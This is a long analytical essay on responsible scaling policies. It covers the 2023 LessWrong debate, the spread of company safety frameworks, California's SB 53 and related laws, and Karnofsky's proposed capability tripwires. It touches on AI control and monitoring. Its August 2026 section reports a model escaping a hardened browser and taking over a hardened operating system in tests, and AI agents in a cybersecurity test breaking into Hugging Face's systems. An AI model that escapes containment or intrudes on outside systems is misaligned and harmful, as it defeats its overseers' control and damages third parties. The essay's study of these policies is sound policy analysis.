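Hubinger answered the same night. He found the post frustrating because almost all of it was about whether existing RSPs were sufficient, and he agreed that they were not. He thought the important question was whether putting RSPs into law now would make stricter laws easier or harder to pass later. Campos thought that dangerous systems would arrive before anyone had time to revise a weak law, but Hubinger expected the growing economic importance of AI to give lawmakers many more chances to do so.

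Christiano's condition depended on the same forecast, so much of the dispute was about politics over the following few years, which better reasoning about tests and thresholds could not settle in October 2023.

### The name and the trigger

Habryka ran Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, and Greenblatt was a researcher at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. In their conversation, *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*, Habryka complained that the name implied that a company could scale responsibly and that continuing to scale was normal. He preferred "Conditional Pause Commitments", under which companies would say when they would stop scaling and when they would start again. Greenblatt agreed that this name was better, though it left out the safeguards that determine whether a pause is needed. Christiano had already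 written that "responsible scaling policy" might not be the right name, and Campos wanted "Voluntary Safety Commitments".

Habryka also noticed that people were treating RSPs both as forecasts of what a company expects to do, which it should revise whenever its expectations change, and as promises, which it would be a kind of cheating to revise. He suspected that companies, knowing they would be held to whatever they wrote, would leave out their most important decisions. His example was Anthropic's undefined ASL-4, which he called an IOU. Greenblatt gave 60 percent odds that Anthropic would produce ASL-4 tests and some specific safeguards within two years if no model reached ASL-3 first. Habryka found that about right but worried about the other 40 percent, in which critics would have stopped pressing Anthropic in return for something that never came.

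Akash Wasil, a persistent critic in these threads, said that Anthropic's existing policy did not make clear when the company would stop training. A defender replied, with some irritation, that the policy stated the conditions in bold type. Habryka sided with Wasil on the substance, arguing that the main thing that could halt training was a list of security measures, which Anthropic could carry out whenever it liked. The defender held that the order still mattered, since Anthropic had promised to have the security in place before it had the model and might not be ready in time. But the defender accepted that this was a fairly weak commitment to pause and that much depended on the missing definition of ASL-4. Neither expected to convince the other, and one of them set up a prediction market on whether the security rules would cause a pause.

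Wasil thought that developers should have to show that a model was safe before building it, whereas RSPs let companies continue until a test found danger. Another commenter answered that a test showing that a model is too weak to cause serious harm is itself an argument for its safety, and a good one for the models of 2023. That seems right for weak models, but the argument no longer applies once models are capable of serious harm.

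Greenblatt and Habryka spent longest on that point. Greenblatt was fairly confident that tests could show when the chance of disaster from a slightly larger model passed 1 percent, though 0.1 percent would be harder. Habryka accepted much of this for a model that nobody had trained to pass the tests. But he argued that a company that had stopped would stand to gain billions of dollars by meeting the conditions for starting again, and would keep adjusting the model until it met them. Greenblatt agreed that those conditions were very tricky, and said he was confident only about tests for detecting danger. He hoped to show that an AI could not do serious harm under the restrictions placed on it, even if it wanted to, but admitted that this would not work for systems far beyond human ability.

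A commenter on Stein-Perlman's *ARC Evals Responsible Scaling Policies* (2023), a post that shared METR's description of these policies, had similarly worried that developers might end up making models seem less dangerous than they were, and that the models could then spread widely before anyone found out.

Mowshowitz, an independent writer with a widely read AI newsletter, applied the same concern to what the policies covered. In *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), he wrote that nobody had shown anything close to a responsible policy on which models they were willing to train. He thought Anthropic had something approaching a responsible policy on which models to release, provided the model was safe to exist and to test. This understates version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy, which did have rules for stopping training. But those rules were about stolen weights, while Mowshowitz and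 Habryka were mainly worried about the model itself.

### METR rewrites its introduction

Some of the anger was about how METR and Anthropic had presented the idea. Wasil described RSPs as a "motte-and-bailey", an argument in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. He feared that policymakers would hear only the bold claim, that companies had the problem under control. He had some reason to worry, because on a podcast on 6 October Dario Amodei had described Anthropic's policy as a position between two extremes and said that one of them, to stop building the technology, made little sense to him.

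METR changed its post on 26 October. The September text, copied to a forum as *ARC Evals Responsible Scaling Practices* (2023), introduced RSPs as "one of the most promising paths forward" for reducing the risk of major catastrophes and called them "a pragmatic middle ground" between supporters of a moratorium and people who thought it too early to worry. It also reassured companies that good RSPs would not be unduly burdensome.

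In the new introduction, METR claimed only that widespread adoption of high-quality RSPs would significantly reduce risk compared with business as usual. It added that voluntary commitments would probably be insufficient and that it did not intend RSPs as a substitute for regulation, "now or in the future". It replaced "middle ground" with "broad appeal", and it qualified its argument that RSPs would halt development when danger appeared, adding in brackets that the evaluations had to be sufficiently accurate. It now described adopting an RSP as ideally a signal of how likely a developer was to recognise danger and react, rather than a reliable signal that the developer would do so.

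According to a footnote, the reason was that readers had worried METR would seem to be presenting RSPs as a good substitute for regulation, or conditional pauses as a good substitute for an immediate pause that the world could reliably achieve. METR said its staff held differing views on regulation and pauses.

Campos had asked for a prominent disclaimer of this kind a day earlier, but Wasil and others had been complaining for almost two weeks, and METR did not say whose feedback it had acted on. The criticism clearly changed the text, and METR seems to have learned from it that readers could not tell what it believed. It is much less clear that the criticism changed anyone's beliefs, because Christiano had written two days earlier that voluntary RSPs were no substitute for regulation, and the original post had already mentioned regulation as a later step.

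### Who moved, and whether jobs explain it

| | Work in autumn 2023 | View of RSPs |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | Anthropic; helped draft its policy | Strongly for; existing ones insufficient |
| Christiano | Alignment Research Center, then METR's parent; designed much of the framework | For, with regulation; unsure of the name |
| Karnofsky | Open Philanthropy; helped METR; married to Anthropic's president | For, though he would prefer a global pause |
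| Greenblatt | Redwood Research | Mildly for |
| Habryka | Lightcone Infrastructure | Liked conditional commitments; distrusted the actual policies |
| Campos | SaferAI | Against the framework; wanted to keep parts of it |
| Mowshowitz | Independent writer | Thought that nobody had a responsible one yet |

The three main defenders had all helped create RSPs, and all had some connection to Anthropic. Christiano sat on its Long-Term Benefit Trust. None of the critics worked for an AI developer. The two sides did differ in their ties to developers, but the defenders' role in designing RSPs explains the split at least as well as employment does, since people tend to defend what they have designed. Only Hubinger was employed by Anthropic, and both Christiano and Karnofsky said publicly that a global pause would be safer than the policy they were promoting, which was not the company's message.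 Greenblatt was mildly in favour despite having had no part in the design.

The two sides were also closer than the titles of their posts suggest. MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023) argued that there was no responsible scaling of frontier AI, because any technical progress towards smarter-than-human systems carried an unacceptable risk. This was about the most pessimistic position available, yet even MIRI thought it good for companies to start noting the conditions under which they would pause. Campos thought it was a sound principle for a company to state safety requirements that it had to meet to continue. Hubinger and Christiano accepted that existing policies were inadequate and that governments had to act. Almost none of these people opposed the basic if-then form, although many of them had probably already found it reasonable before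 October.

None of the main participants publicly switched sides that autumn on whether promoting RSPs would help or hurt. Their concessions were about wording, the name and the missing ASL-4. Wasil told Karnofsky that he would have been less critical if METR and Anthropic had been as open about the need for regulation, but he still thought the framework was wrong. Greenblatt's view shifted somewhat later. In a review of the conversation, he called himself more cynical and wished he had said that companies probably would not pause on their own, so voluntary RSPs could help mainly by building consensus or motivating work on safeguards. He attributed part of the difference to having argued the optimistic side in 2023.

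The remaining disagreement was largely about trust, and personal connections probably counted for more than arguments. One of Hubinger's critics wrote that he was well disposed towards RSPs almost entirely because he had met people from Anthropic and METR, and that he could not reconcile their thoughtfulness with the document they had produced.

Votes on LessWrong are weak evidence of which side readers agreed with. On the forum's index, Christiano's post has 220 points and Karnofsky's 200, compared with 123 for Campos's post and 99 for the conversation between Habryka and Greenblatt. But readers also vote for clarity, candour and authors they respect, and a reader could easily have voted for both Christiano's post and Campos's.

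Habryka expected this kind of open disagreement to become rarer. He believed that most people working on AI safety already worked for the companies building the most advanced AI, and that within a few years so many careers would depend on good relations with those companies that objections like his would have little influence. That was why he was objecting early. Greenblatt shared some of the worry and suggested that safety staff at the labs write down, while they could still think clearly about it, what would make them resign publicly.

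## OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other developers: imitation, pledges and law

The British government asked companies to write responsible scaling policies while researchers were debating them on LessWrong. In September 2023 Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, asked several leading AI companies to set out their safety policies before the summit at Bletchley Park. According to the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), the request covered nine areas, starting with "responsible capability scaling", a framework for managing risk as companies make their systems more capable. The companies published their answers on 27 October, five days before the summit.

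In a press release that day, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* (2023), the government described responsible capability scaling as a new framework that several companies were already putting into practice. Only Anthropic had published such a policy by then, so "several" must have included companies that had only plans or internal procedures. The government was asking the whole industry for a framework that a nonprofit and a few companies had developed first.

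For its answer to the request, *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic only had to summarise the policy it had published in September. The company welcomed the government's support, said it hoped every frontier developer would adopt such a policy, and called the promise to pause perhaps the most notable aspect of its own.

### OpenAI picks another name

OpenAI had no such policy to send. In its answer, dated 26 October, OpenAI (2023) said it was writing a "Preparedness Framework". It had avoided the term "responsible scaling policy", it explained, because models could become much more capable without much more scale, for instance through better algorithms. In another post that month, OpenAI introduced the team that would do the work, led by Aleksander Madry, and called the document a "Risk-Informed Development Policy".

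OpenAI's reason for avoiding Anthropic's term is weak. Anthropic's answer to the same request defined "scaling" to include algorithmic improvements, so both policies covered them. OpenAI may have disliked the term, as did many researchers with no commercial stake. It may also have been reluctant to adopt a competitor's label, a reluctance Amodei had expected.

OpenAI already ran a Deployment Safety Board with Microsoft, which had to approve the release of any model above a certain capability level and had reviewed GPT-4. OpenAI noted that the board had some features people associated with RSPs, although it ruled only on releases, not on training. Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI had also let the Alignment Research Center, METR's parent, test whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources. One of the risks OpenAI planned to track was "autonomous replication and adaptation", the ability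 METR had used as its main example a month earlier. The summit probably explains why OpenAI made its announcement that week, but the company had dealt with METR's staff on such tests well before any government asked.

OpenAI (2023) published the first version of its Preparedness Framework on 18 December and called it a living document. Axios' *OpenAI touts 'scientific approach' to measure catastrophic risk* (2023) describes how OpenAI scored each kind of risk as low, medium, high or critical, before and after safeguards. OpenAI would release only models that scored medium or below, and it committed to pause development only if it could not bring a model's risk below critical. The chief executive made day-to-day decisions and the board was kept informed.

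OpenAI rewrote the framework in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously ruled out releasing any model rated above medium risk, but would now consider releasing a "high risk" model if it had taken appropriate precautions, and even a "critical risk" one if a rival had already released something similar. Part of this contrast comes from a change in what OpenAI measures. The 2023 limit applied to the score after safeguards, so a very capable model could pass if its safeguards were good enough. The levels in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describe what a model can do, and OpenAI then judges separately whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The two rules might allow the same release, but the newer one leaves OpenAI to decide what is sufficient instead of setting a score to aim for, as the older one did.

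In the rewrite, OpenAI also dropped persuasion as a risk category because it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm, and now handles it through its usage rules. The company moved autonomous replication, the danger METR had built its example around, to a list of topics for further research, so OpenAI no longer had a threshold for it.

The best direct evidence of imitation among developers comes from two OpenAI footnotes. OpenAI acknowledged that its new Capabilities Reports and Safeguards Reports, which staff write before deciding on a release, parallel Anthropic's updated policy. It also credited Meta's framework, published more than a year after the first version of OpenAI's, with helping to shape its five criteria for which dangers to track. A danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

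### Google DeepMind and the Seoul pledge

Google DeepMind published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024. Anthropic later wrote that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had both adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its own. That is accurate for OpenAI, but Google DeepMind took eight months. The AI summit in Seoul, which opened four days after the release, fits the timing better. The second version appeared on 4 February 2025, and Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) noted that the Paris summit was a week away. A company with a finished draft may hold it back for a summit, so these dates are better evidence of why Google DeepMind published when it did than of why it wrote a framework.

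In Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to evaluate their models for severe risks and to put the necessary safeguards in place. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) notes that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already released detailed policies. The rest had until the Paris summit to publish theirs. Four more companies signed later. Companies can also count earlier work toward a pledge like this. Before Paris, OpenAI (2025) listed its Preparedness Framework as progress on the promises from Bletchley and Seoul, although it had published the framework five months before Seoul.

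By December 2025 twelve companies had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Besides Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, they were Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Williams and Freund also count eleven adopters besides Anthropic in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post updated in March 2026 for the research institute GovAI.

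METR's undated index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists six signers without a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM summarised its existing practices instead, and Samsung wrote a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Those eight and the twelve publishers add up to the twenty signers, so every company that METR counts as having published a framework seems to have signed the pledge.

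### What the twelve frameworks have in common

METR checked each framework for nine elements. The table shows how many of the twelve contain each one and which companies left it out.

| Element | Frameworks | Missing from |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for released models | 12 | None |
| Accountability | 12 | None |
| Procedure for updating the policy | 12 | None |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
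| Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Magic, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Getting a model's full ability out of it in tests | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |

Any sensible corporate policy would contain the three universal elements, even one written without knowledge of if-then commitments. The elements that distinguish an RSP are less common, and only six companies have all nine elements: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA set no capability threshold, so their frameworks lack the "if" of an if-then commitment. The risks Cohere covers include malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code, which makes its framework closer to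 an ordinary product-safety policy than to what METR proposed in 2023.

METR recorded whether an element was present, not how strong it was. It counted both Meta and xAI as having thresholds. Meta wrote that it will stop development if a model reaches its critical threshold and the company cannot reduce the risk, while xAI described thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize". METR also assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, written before the company dropped its pause commitment, so the figure of eight for halting development would now be lower.

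The least common element of these policies is an effort to elicit a model's full capabilities during testing. A company that skips this step can record results below its own capability thresholds for a long time without breaking any of its written rules.

### Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind compared

The next table covers the three companies that had policies before Seoul. Anthropic's column describes the February 2026 rewrite of its policy, and METR's *Published company policies* lists revisions of that rewrite up to version 3.4. Google DeepMind's column follows its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), and OpenAI's follows its 2025 policy.

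| | Anthropic (3.0) | OpenAI (version 2) | Google DeepMind (3.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk areas | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by a model with access to sensitive systems; automated AI research | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation; AI research and misalignment |
| Thresholds | Safeguards specified only for the next level of ability | "High" for worsening known dangers, "Critical" for creating new ones | "Critical" levels for severe harm; lower "tracked" levels in some areas |
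| If safeguards are late | No promise to pause; existing ASL-3 protections stay; regular public Risk Reports | No release at High; at Critical, development halts until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No external release until the remaining risk is acceptable; training can continue if security is adequate |
| Who decides | The company, with a Responsible Scaling Officer checking compliance; the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust approve Risk Reports that rely on comparisons with rivals | A Safety Advisory Group recommends, company leaders decide, a board committee oversees | "The appropriate governance function", which Google DeepMind doesn't name |
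| If rivals are less careful | Stronger measures only if others adopt them or Anthropic has a clear lead | May lower its safeguards, on three conditions | May count rivals' weaker safeguards as a sign that its own release adds little risk |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind agree on the main dangers but measure them differently. All three, for example, worry that AI will speed up AI research. Anthropic's threshold is a model that could compress two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year. OpenAI's Critical level is a model that outperforms human research scientists, or one that brings about a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind has one level for AI that has substantially accelerated progress, and another for AI that can do the work of any of Google's capability research teams at about the same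 cost.

If AI tripled the pace of progress, it would pass Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's fivefold one, and Google DeepMind would have to decide whether threefold counts as substantial. This comparison ignores the difference in baselines. It suggests that the companies borrowed the form of the policies but set the thresholds themselves, as METR had intended.

Clauses that let a developer loosen its own safeguards also spread. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". Williams and Freund point out that the second version, from October 2024, extended this to cases where any rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Six months later, OpenAI added a clause that lets it lower its safeguards if it has rigorously confirmed that a rival released a dangerous model with weaker ones.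 OpenAI must also judge that overall risk would not rise meaningfully, publicly acknowledge the change, and stay more protective than the rival.

That last condition prevents a company from undercutting its rivals, but it also means that a company only has to be more careful than the least careful developer. Google DeepMind has no separate clause about competitors and instead considers them in its ordinary assessment, where another company's weak safeguards can be a reason to accept the remaining risk. It also says that its recommended security levels would have limited social value unless the whole field applied them.

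Competition can also lead developers to strengthen their safeguards. Under its 2026 policy, Anthropic must make a significant effort to match a rival's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they work better than its own and cost about the same.

Google DeepMind is the vaguest of the three about who makes decisions. Its governance section is a single paragraph that mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews but names no committee or officer. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, finds that section thin and the framework still reliant on internal judgement, with limited external accountability. The other two companies name their decision-makers, but all three judge for themselves whether a model has crossed a threshold.

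### A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level

In August 2026, OpenAI faced a serious test of whether it would follow its framework. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, dated 7 August, it wrote that it could not rule out that Astra, a forthcoming model, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal. OpenAI paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

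On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first model to cross the threshold. In expert-led tests, Astra had broken out of a hardened browser and taken full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI wrote that it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release over several weeks, and that the safeguards were now good enough for release.

Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI was to halt further development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026 it described a narrower restriction, under which some training and testing of Astra continued because they met the new requirements, while many other workloads waited. OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks after a separate event in which AI agents taking one of its cybersecurity tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.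 OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but by 18 August it was still promising, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), to revise it.

Even so, the framework had some effect. It gave OpenAI a published definition to test Astra against, and the finding triggered stricter rules that took time and computation. OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computation as the activity it monitors. This is close to the urgency about safeguards that Karnofsky had hoped for. The episode is weaker evidence for the pause commitment, because OpenAI wanted to release the model and also decided when the safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI would probably have tightened security after the break-in at Hugging Face even without a framework.

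### From pledges to law

Companies that signed the Seoul pledge but published no safety framework faced no penalty. California, New York and the European Union have since made parts of the pledge compulsory.

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. The developer must describe, among other things, how it defines and assesses its thresholds for deciding whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. It must also report on catastrophic risk every quarter. According to Anthropic, New York's RAISE Act similarly requires developers to create and publish frameworks for assessing and managing such risks.

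In Europe, the AI Act sets the obligations, and a Code of Practice fills in the details for companies that sign it. The Code goes further than SB 53 on thresholds. For each major risk, a signatory must define measurable tiers based on what models can do, including at least one tier that its current model has not reached. This requirement addresses the weakness Habryka saw in Anthropic's first policy, which left ASL-4 undefined.

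None of the three sets a level of capability at which every company must stop. Larkfield, the fictional company from the first section, could meet the threshold requirements of California's SB 53 by promising to write a report when its model scores 60 percent, and then writing the report. But SB 53 does require companies to keep their promises, so a company that publishes a strict framework and quietly ignores it is now breaking the law.

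That duty also gives companies a reason to promise less, as Habryka had warned in 2023. Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a separate document for regulators. OpenAI (2026) introduced its version, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, that May to explain how its practices match the California law and the European Code. It wrote that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements. The *Frontier Governance Framework* defines catastrophe as 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the Preparedness Framework sets the threshold at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The law therefore brought smaller disasters into scope, but a company can keep its most demanding promises in the voluntary document, where it is freer to change them.

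Karnofsky considers these laws a partial success. As he had hoped, lawmakers turned a practice that several companies already followed into a legal minimum. But he doesn't think this is enough, and Williams and Freund quote him as saying that "sufficient regulation isn't looking likely". Habryka doesn't consider these laws if-then regulation at all. California, New York and the EU require companies to write the "if" themselves, and let them choose most of the "then" as well.

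Habryka describes the laws correctly, and his description is compatible with Karnofsky's modest claim. It is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's statement, on releasing its 2026 policy, that encouraging such transparency frameworks was "exactly what our RSP had set out to do". In 2023 Anthropic had told the British government that the most notable part of its policy was a commitment to pause, and no government has made such a commitment compulsory. Lawmakers mostly adopted METR's fifth component, accountability, and even there much depends on what the companies choose to report about themselves.

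### How much of the uptake pressure explains

Pressure from the Seoul pledge best explains why nine of the eleven adopters besides Anthropic published frameworks. All nine published after Seoul, and all seem to have signed the pledge. But the pressure was weak. Eight of the twenty signers never published a comparable framework, and those who did were free to decide what went into it. A company could keep its word without including thresholds, and three left them out. The pledge therefore doesn't explain well why Meta, Microsoft and G42 included all of METR's elements while Cohere included four. Someone at each of the first three presumably thought the extra elements were worth including, perhaps because they were persuaded or because they were imitating the leading companies more closely.

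Pressure explains much less about OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The summits affected when both announced their plans, but OpenAI had a release board and had worked with METR's parent organisation before Anthropic published anything, and Google DeepMind staff had co-written *Model evaluation for extreme risks* in 2023. Common origin and imitation of Anthropic are both plausible explanations, and the public record doesn't clearly show which is right. OpenAI's footnotes show that it copied some of Anthropic's procedures in 2025, but by then its own framework was over a year old.

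Law explains almost none of the first wave of adoption, because the laws came later and drew on the companies' frameworks. Williams and Freund describe these frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's rules. Companies may still have written frameworks early because they expected regulation and wanted to shape it, though there would be little public evidence of that motive. The law matters more now, because a company covered by SB 53 can no longer abandon its framework entirely when its rivals do.

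This explanation fits the governments less well. Britain's request spread the idea to companies with few ties to METR or Anthropic, but Britain had faced no similar pressure and could have asked for licences or outside audits instead.

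## Karnofsky at Carnegie and the policy institutes

While companies were writing their frameworks, people at policy institutes were spreading the term "if-then commitments", which wasn't tied to any company. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence for policymakers, calls these commitments "a key part" of frontier safety frameworks. Its example, a model that can help novices make weapons of mass destruction, is close to the one Holden Karnofsky had used at the Carnegie Endowment in 2024.

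Karnofsky credited the phrase "if-then commitment" to an earlier paper, but he was the one who used it to explain the framework at length to people who had never heard of an RSP. The phrase avoided the words "responsible" and "scaling", which had annoyed critics such as Habryka. It also named something smaller than an RSP, which in METR's sense has five components and needs a company to carry them out. An if-then commitment is a single conditional rule that a regulator or standards body could also write.

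### Leaving Open Philanthropy

Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, which recommends charities, and then Open Philanthropy, which the Berkman Klein Center describes as one of the largest funders of AI risk reduction since 2015. In 2023, while at Open Philanthropy, he helped METR develop responsible scaling policies. He left in April 2024 to become a visiting scholar at Carnegie.

Karnofsky explained the move publicly. He no longer did much grantmaking, but he had overseen grants for years and people were still unsure how much say he had. He wanted to get away from the power dynamics of giving out money. He also thought Open Philanthropy would benefit from less ambiguity about his role, especially since he was married to the president of a major AI company. However, he stayed on Open Philanthropy's board for the time being.

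Karnofsky chose Carnegie partly to bring responsible scaling to a new audience. Its network was well outside his own and included people who knew international affairs, and he thought the idea had a particularly good chance of appealing to people outside the circles that already worried about AI. The movement explanation therefore describes Carnegie better than it describes him. But Carnegie's president, Tino Cuéllar, already took the largest AI risks seriously, and its leaders had told Karnofsky that they liked his work. Carnegie takes no institutional positions on policy, so it did not endorse the idea by publishing it.

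### The September primer

The Carnegie Endowment published Karnofsky's primer in September 2024. He built it around the weapons-advice example that Larkfield followed in the first section, which he wrote himself so that no company's commercial or legal aims would shape it. He then compared the example with the three detailed policies that existed. OpenAI's "High" level assumed that the would-be attacker had basic training in a relevant field, slightly more than the college graduate in his example. Anthropic's threshold was vaguer. Google DeepMind had listed dangerous capabilities and possible safeguards without saying which safeguards went with which capability. Karnofsky concluded that all three overlapped significantly with his example, so a newcomer could see the three differently named documents as versions of one idea.

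Karnofsky said that commitments had practical benefits beyond the broad appeal METR had already argued for. A commitment would give test designers a definite question to answer: whether a model is close to the threshold. Like METR, he thought a commitment would help a company plan its protections. Anthropic had said that its security and safety teams had to expand greatly to have a reasonable chance of being ready for ASL-3.

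Karnofsky also sketched a timetable in which more companies, governments and nonprofits would publish voluntary commitments over the next year or two. Industry standards and outside audits would follow, and in perhaps two years policymakers could turn the commitments that had proved practical into regulation. Laws arrived roughly on that schedule, but they largely let companies decide what to commit to.

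The primer is frank about what might go wrong:

- The science was so young that many of the tests and safeguards might look ill-conceived within a year or two. If AI advanced very quickly, the commitments would probably not be ready.
- No test can fully rule out that a model has a dangerous ability, so people who think the risks are huge and imminent may never find the approach cautious enough.
- The approach suits a few large disasters that someone could prevent in advance. It does not suit harms that build up through many small incidents.
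- Careful companies might keep their commitments while careless ones rushed ahead.
- Anyone can strip the protections from a model whose weights are public. The rule for a dangerous model might then have to be that nobody may release it openly, and Karnofsky left open whether the benefits of open models would outweigh that.

Karnofsky also assumed, for the sake of the example, that the commitment would do more good than harm. That depends on which weapons count as catastrophic and how likely an attack is, and the primer doesn't resolve either question. Campos had made the same complaint about METR's thresholds a year earlier, and Karnofsky's next paper partly addressed it.

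### Six tripwires, and one of them worked through

Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, observed that companies had published their capability thresholds, which he called tripwires, without explaining how they chose them. He proposed five criteria for a tripwire: it corresponds to a plausible danger, the danger is hard to guard against, the possible damage is very high, the description is clear enough to build a test from, and the capability might arrive fairly soon.

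The criterion about damage matters most. In principle, safeguards should prevent more expected damage than they cost, including the cost of delaying useful AI. Suppose that protections cost $2 billion a year and cut the yearly chance of a $100 billion catastrophe from 3 percent to half a percent. They would prevent $2.5 billion of expected damage a year, slightly more than they cost. Nobody has figures like these for AI, so as a rough screen Karnofsky looked for dangers with a nontrivial likelihood of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial likelihood of more than $10 billion. He thought AI-assisted fraud would probably fail this test because banks would improve their defences after the first incidents.

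Six capabilities met the criteria. For each, Karnofsky described a "limit eval", the hardest test that anyone could in principle run and use for decisions within about a year.

| Tripwire | Possible damage | Limit eval |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding a novice through making a basic chemical or biological weapon | Trillions of dollars | Novices attempt equally hard but harmless laboratory work with the model's help |
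| Helping a moderately funded state match the best weapons experts of 2023 | More than a natural pandemic | Mid-level specialists attempt harmless work that normally takes top experts |
| Raising such a state's cyber operations to the level of top intelligence services | Hard to estimate | Experts attempt very difficult attacks on organisations that have agreed to it |
| Finding or exploiting valuable software flaws dramatically faster | Tens of billions of dollars a year | Specialists search for flaws with the model, and testers compare their results with their usual rate |
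| Making professional persuasion dramatically cheaper | Hard to quantify; could distort elections | Experts use the model to try to beat the best known cost per changed vote |
| Doing the work of a top AI company's research teams, or dramatically speeding up AI progress | Speculative, up to extinction | The model does real AI research tasks, and developers watch for faster progress |

One tripwire concerns a model's ability to find unreported software flaws, which are valuable to attackers because no fix exists yet. A model could find so many that software makers cannot repair them in time, or a state could steal the model and keep its discoveries secret. But software makers could also use the model to find and fix the flaws first, so Karnofsky did not think the ability clearly posed a major risk by itself.

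To estimate the damage, he used the NotPetya attack of 2017, which relied largely on two exploits and cost about $10 billion. If exploits like these became far more common and defenders could not keep up, the damage might reach tens of billions of dollars a year. But many years pass without such an attack, and damage seemed to be trending downward. He concluded that the case for this tripwire was probably weaker than the case for some others.

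Suppose Larkfield adopts this tripwire and decides that "dramatically" means five times faster. Giving professionals the model for months is expensive, so the company first runs a cheaper test, in which the model looks for known flaws in small programs. A model that fails this even with expert prompting would almost certainly be little use to the professionals, so Larkfield can stop there. A later model passes, so the company runs the full test. It recruits 20 vulnerability researchers who together usually find four serious flaws in three months. With the model they find 24, six times as many, so Larkfield must treat the tripwire as crossed. Real attackers might do worse than helpful professionals, but no harder test is practical, and Karnofsky thought a developer at that point should assume a strong possibility of danger.

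Larkfield would then need protections that could resist state-backed attackers. Before releasing the model widely or building a stronger one, it would also study whether the model helps attackers more than defenders. The findings might justify giving defenders early access, which makes little sense for weapons advice.

Karnofsky published the sketch in December 2024, and 20 months later OpenAI was testing Astra against a similar threshold of its own. He had been right that the capability might emerge soon, but in the meantime he had become less sure how severe the danger was. Three of his six tripwires concern cyberattacks or persuasion, yet in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview he recorded in July 2025, he discussed both as overrated risks and called AI research the main thing to worry about.

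Karnofsky's tripwire for AI research has the closest match in company policy, with its two halves corresponding to Google DeepMind's two current levels for AI research. Either may have borrowed from the other, because Karnofsky developed his list in conversations with company teams working on thresholds. In all three of his Carnegie papers he thanked people from METR, Britain's AI Safety Institute, Open Philanthropy, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Carnegie gave if-then commitments a new audience, but the discussion behind the papers still took place largely among the people who had produced the first RSPs.

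### A defence of rough drafts

Six days after the sketch, Karnofsky (2024) replied to critics who found the companies' commitments vague. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, he accepted that the commitments were vague and often lacked much justification. He compared them to a minimum viable product, the rough first version that a technology company releases so it can learn from users and improve it.

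Campos had held up the nuclear industry as the model. Karnofsky replied that nuclear regulators assess a limited set of accidents, those that damage the reactor core, whereas AI could in principle automate anything a human mind can do. He added that the dangerous systems did not exist yet, so there were no accidents to study. Reaching the standards of a mature industry could take decades, and the companies were not going to stop releasing products in the meantime, so he thought the realistic alternative to rough commitments was almost no commitments. He asked critics to worry less about rigour and more about how often companies revised their frameworks and whether they resolved the questions they had listed as open.

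A weakness of the comparison with products is that a poor first version of an app loses a company some customers, while a poor first version of a safety threshold may harm people who never agreed to the risk. Karnofsky's approach works only if the serious dangers arrive after several rounds of revision.

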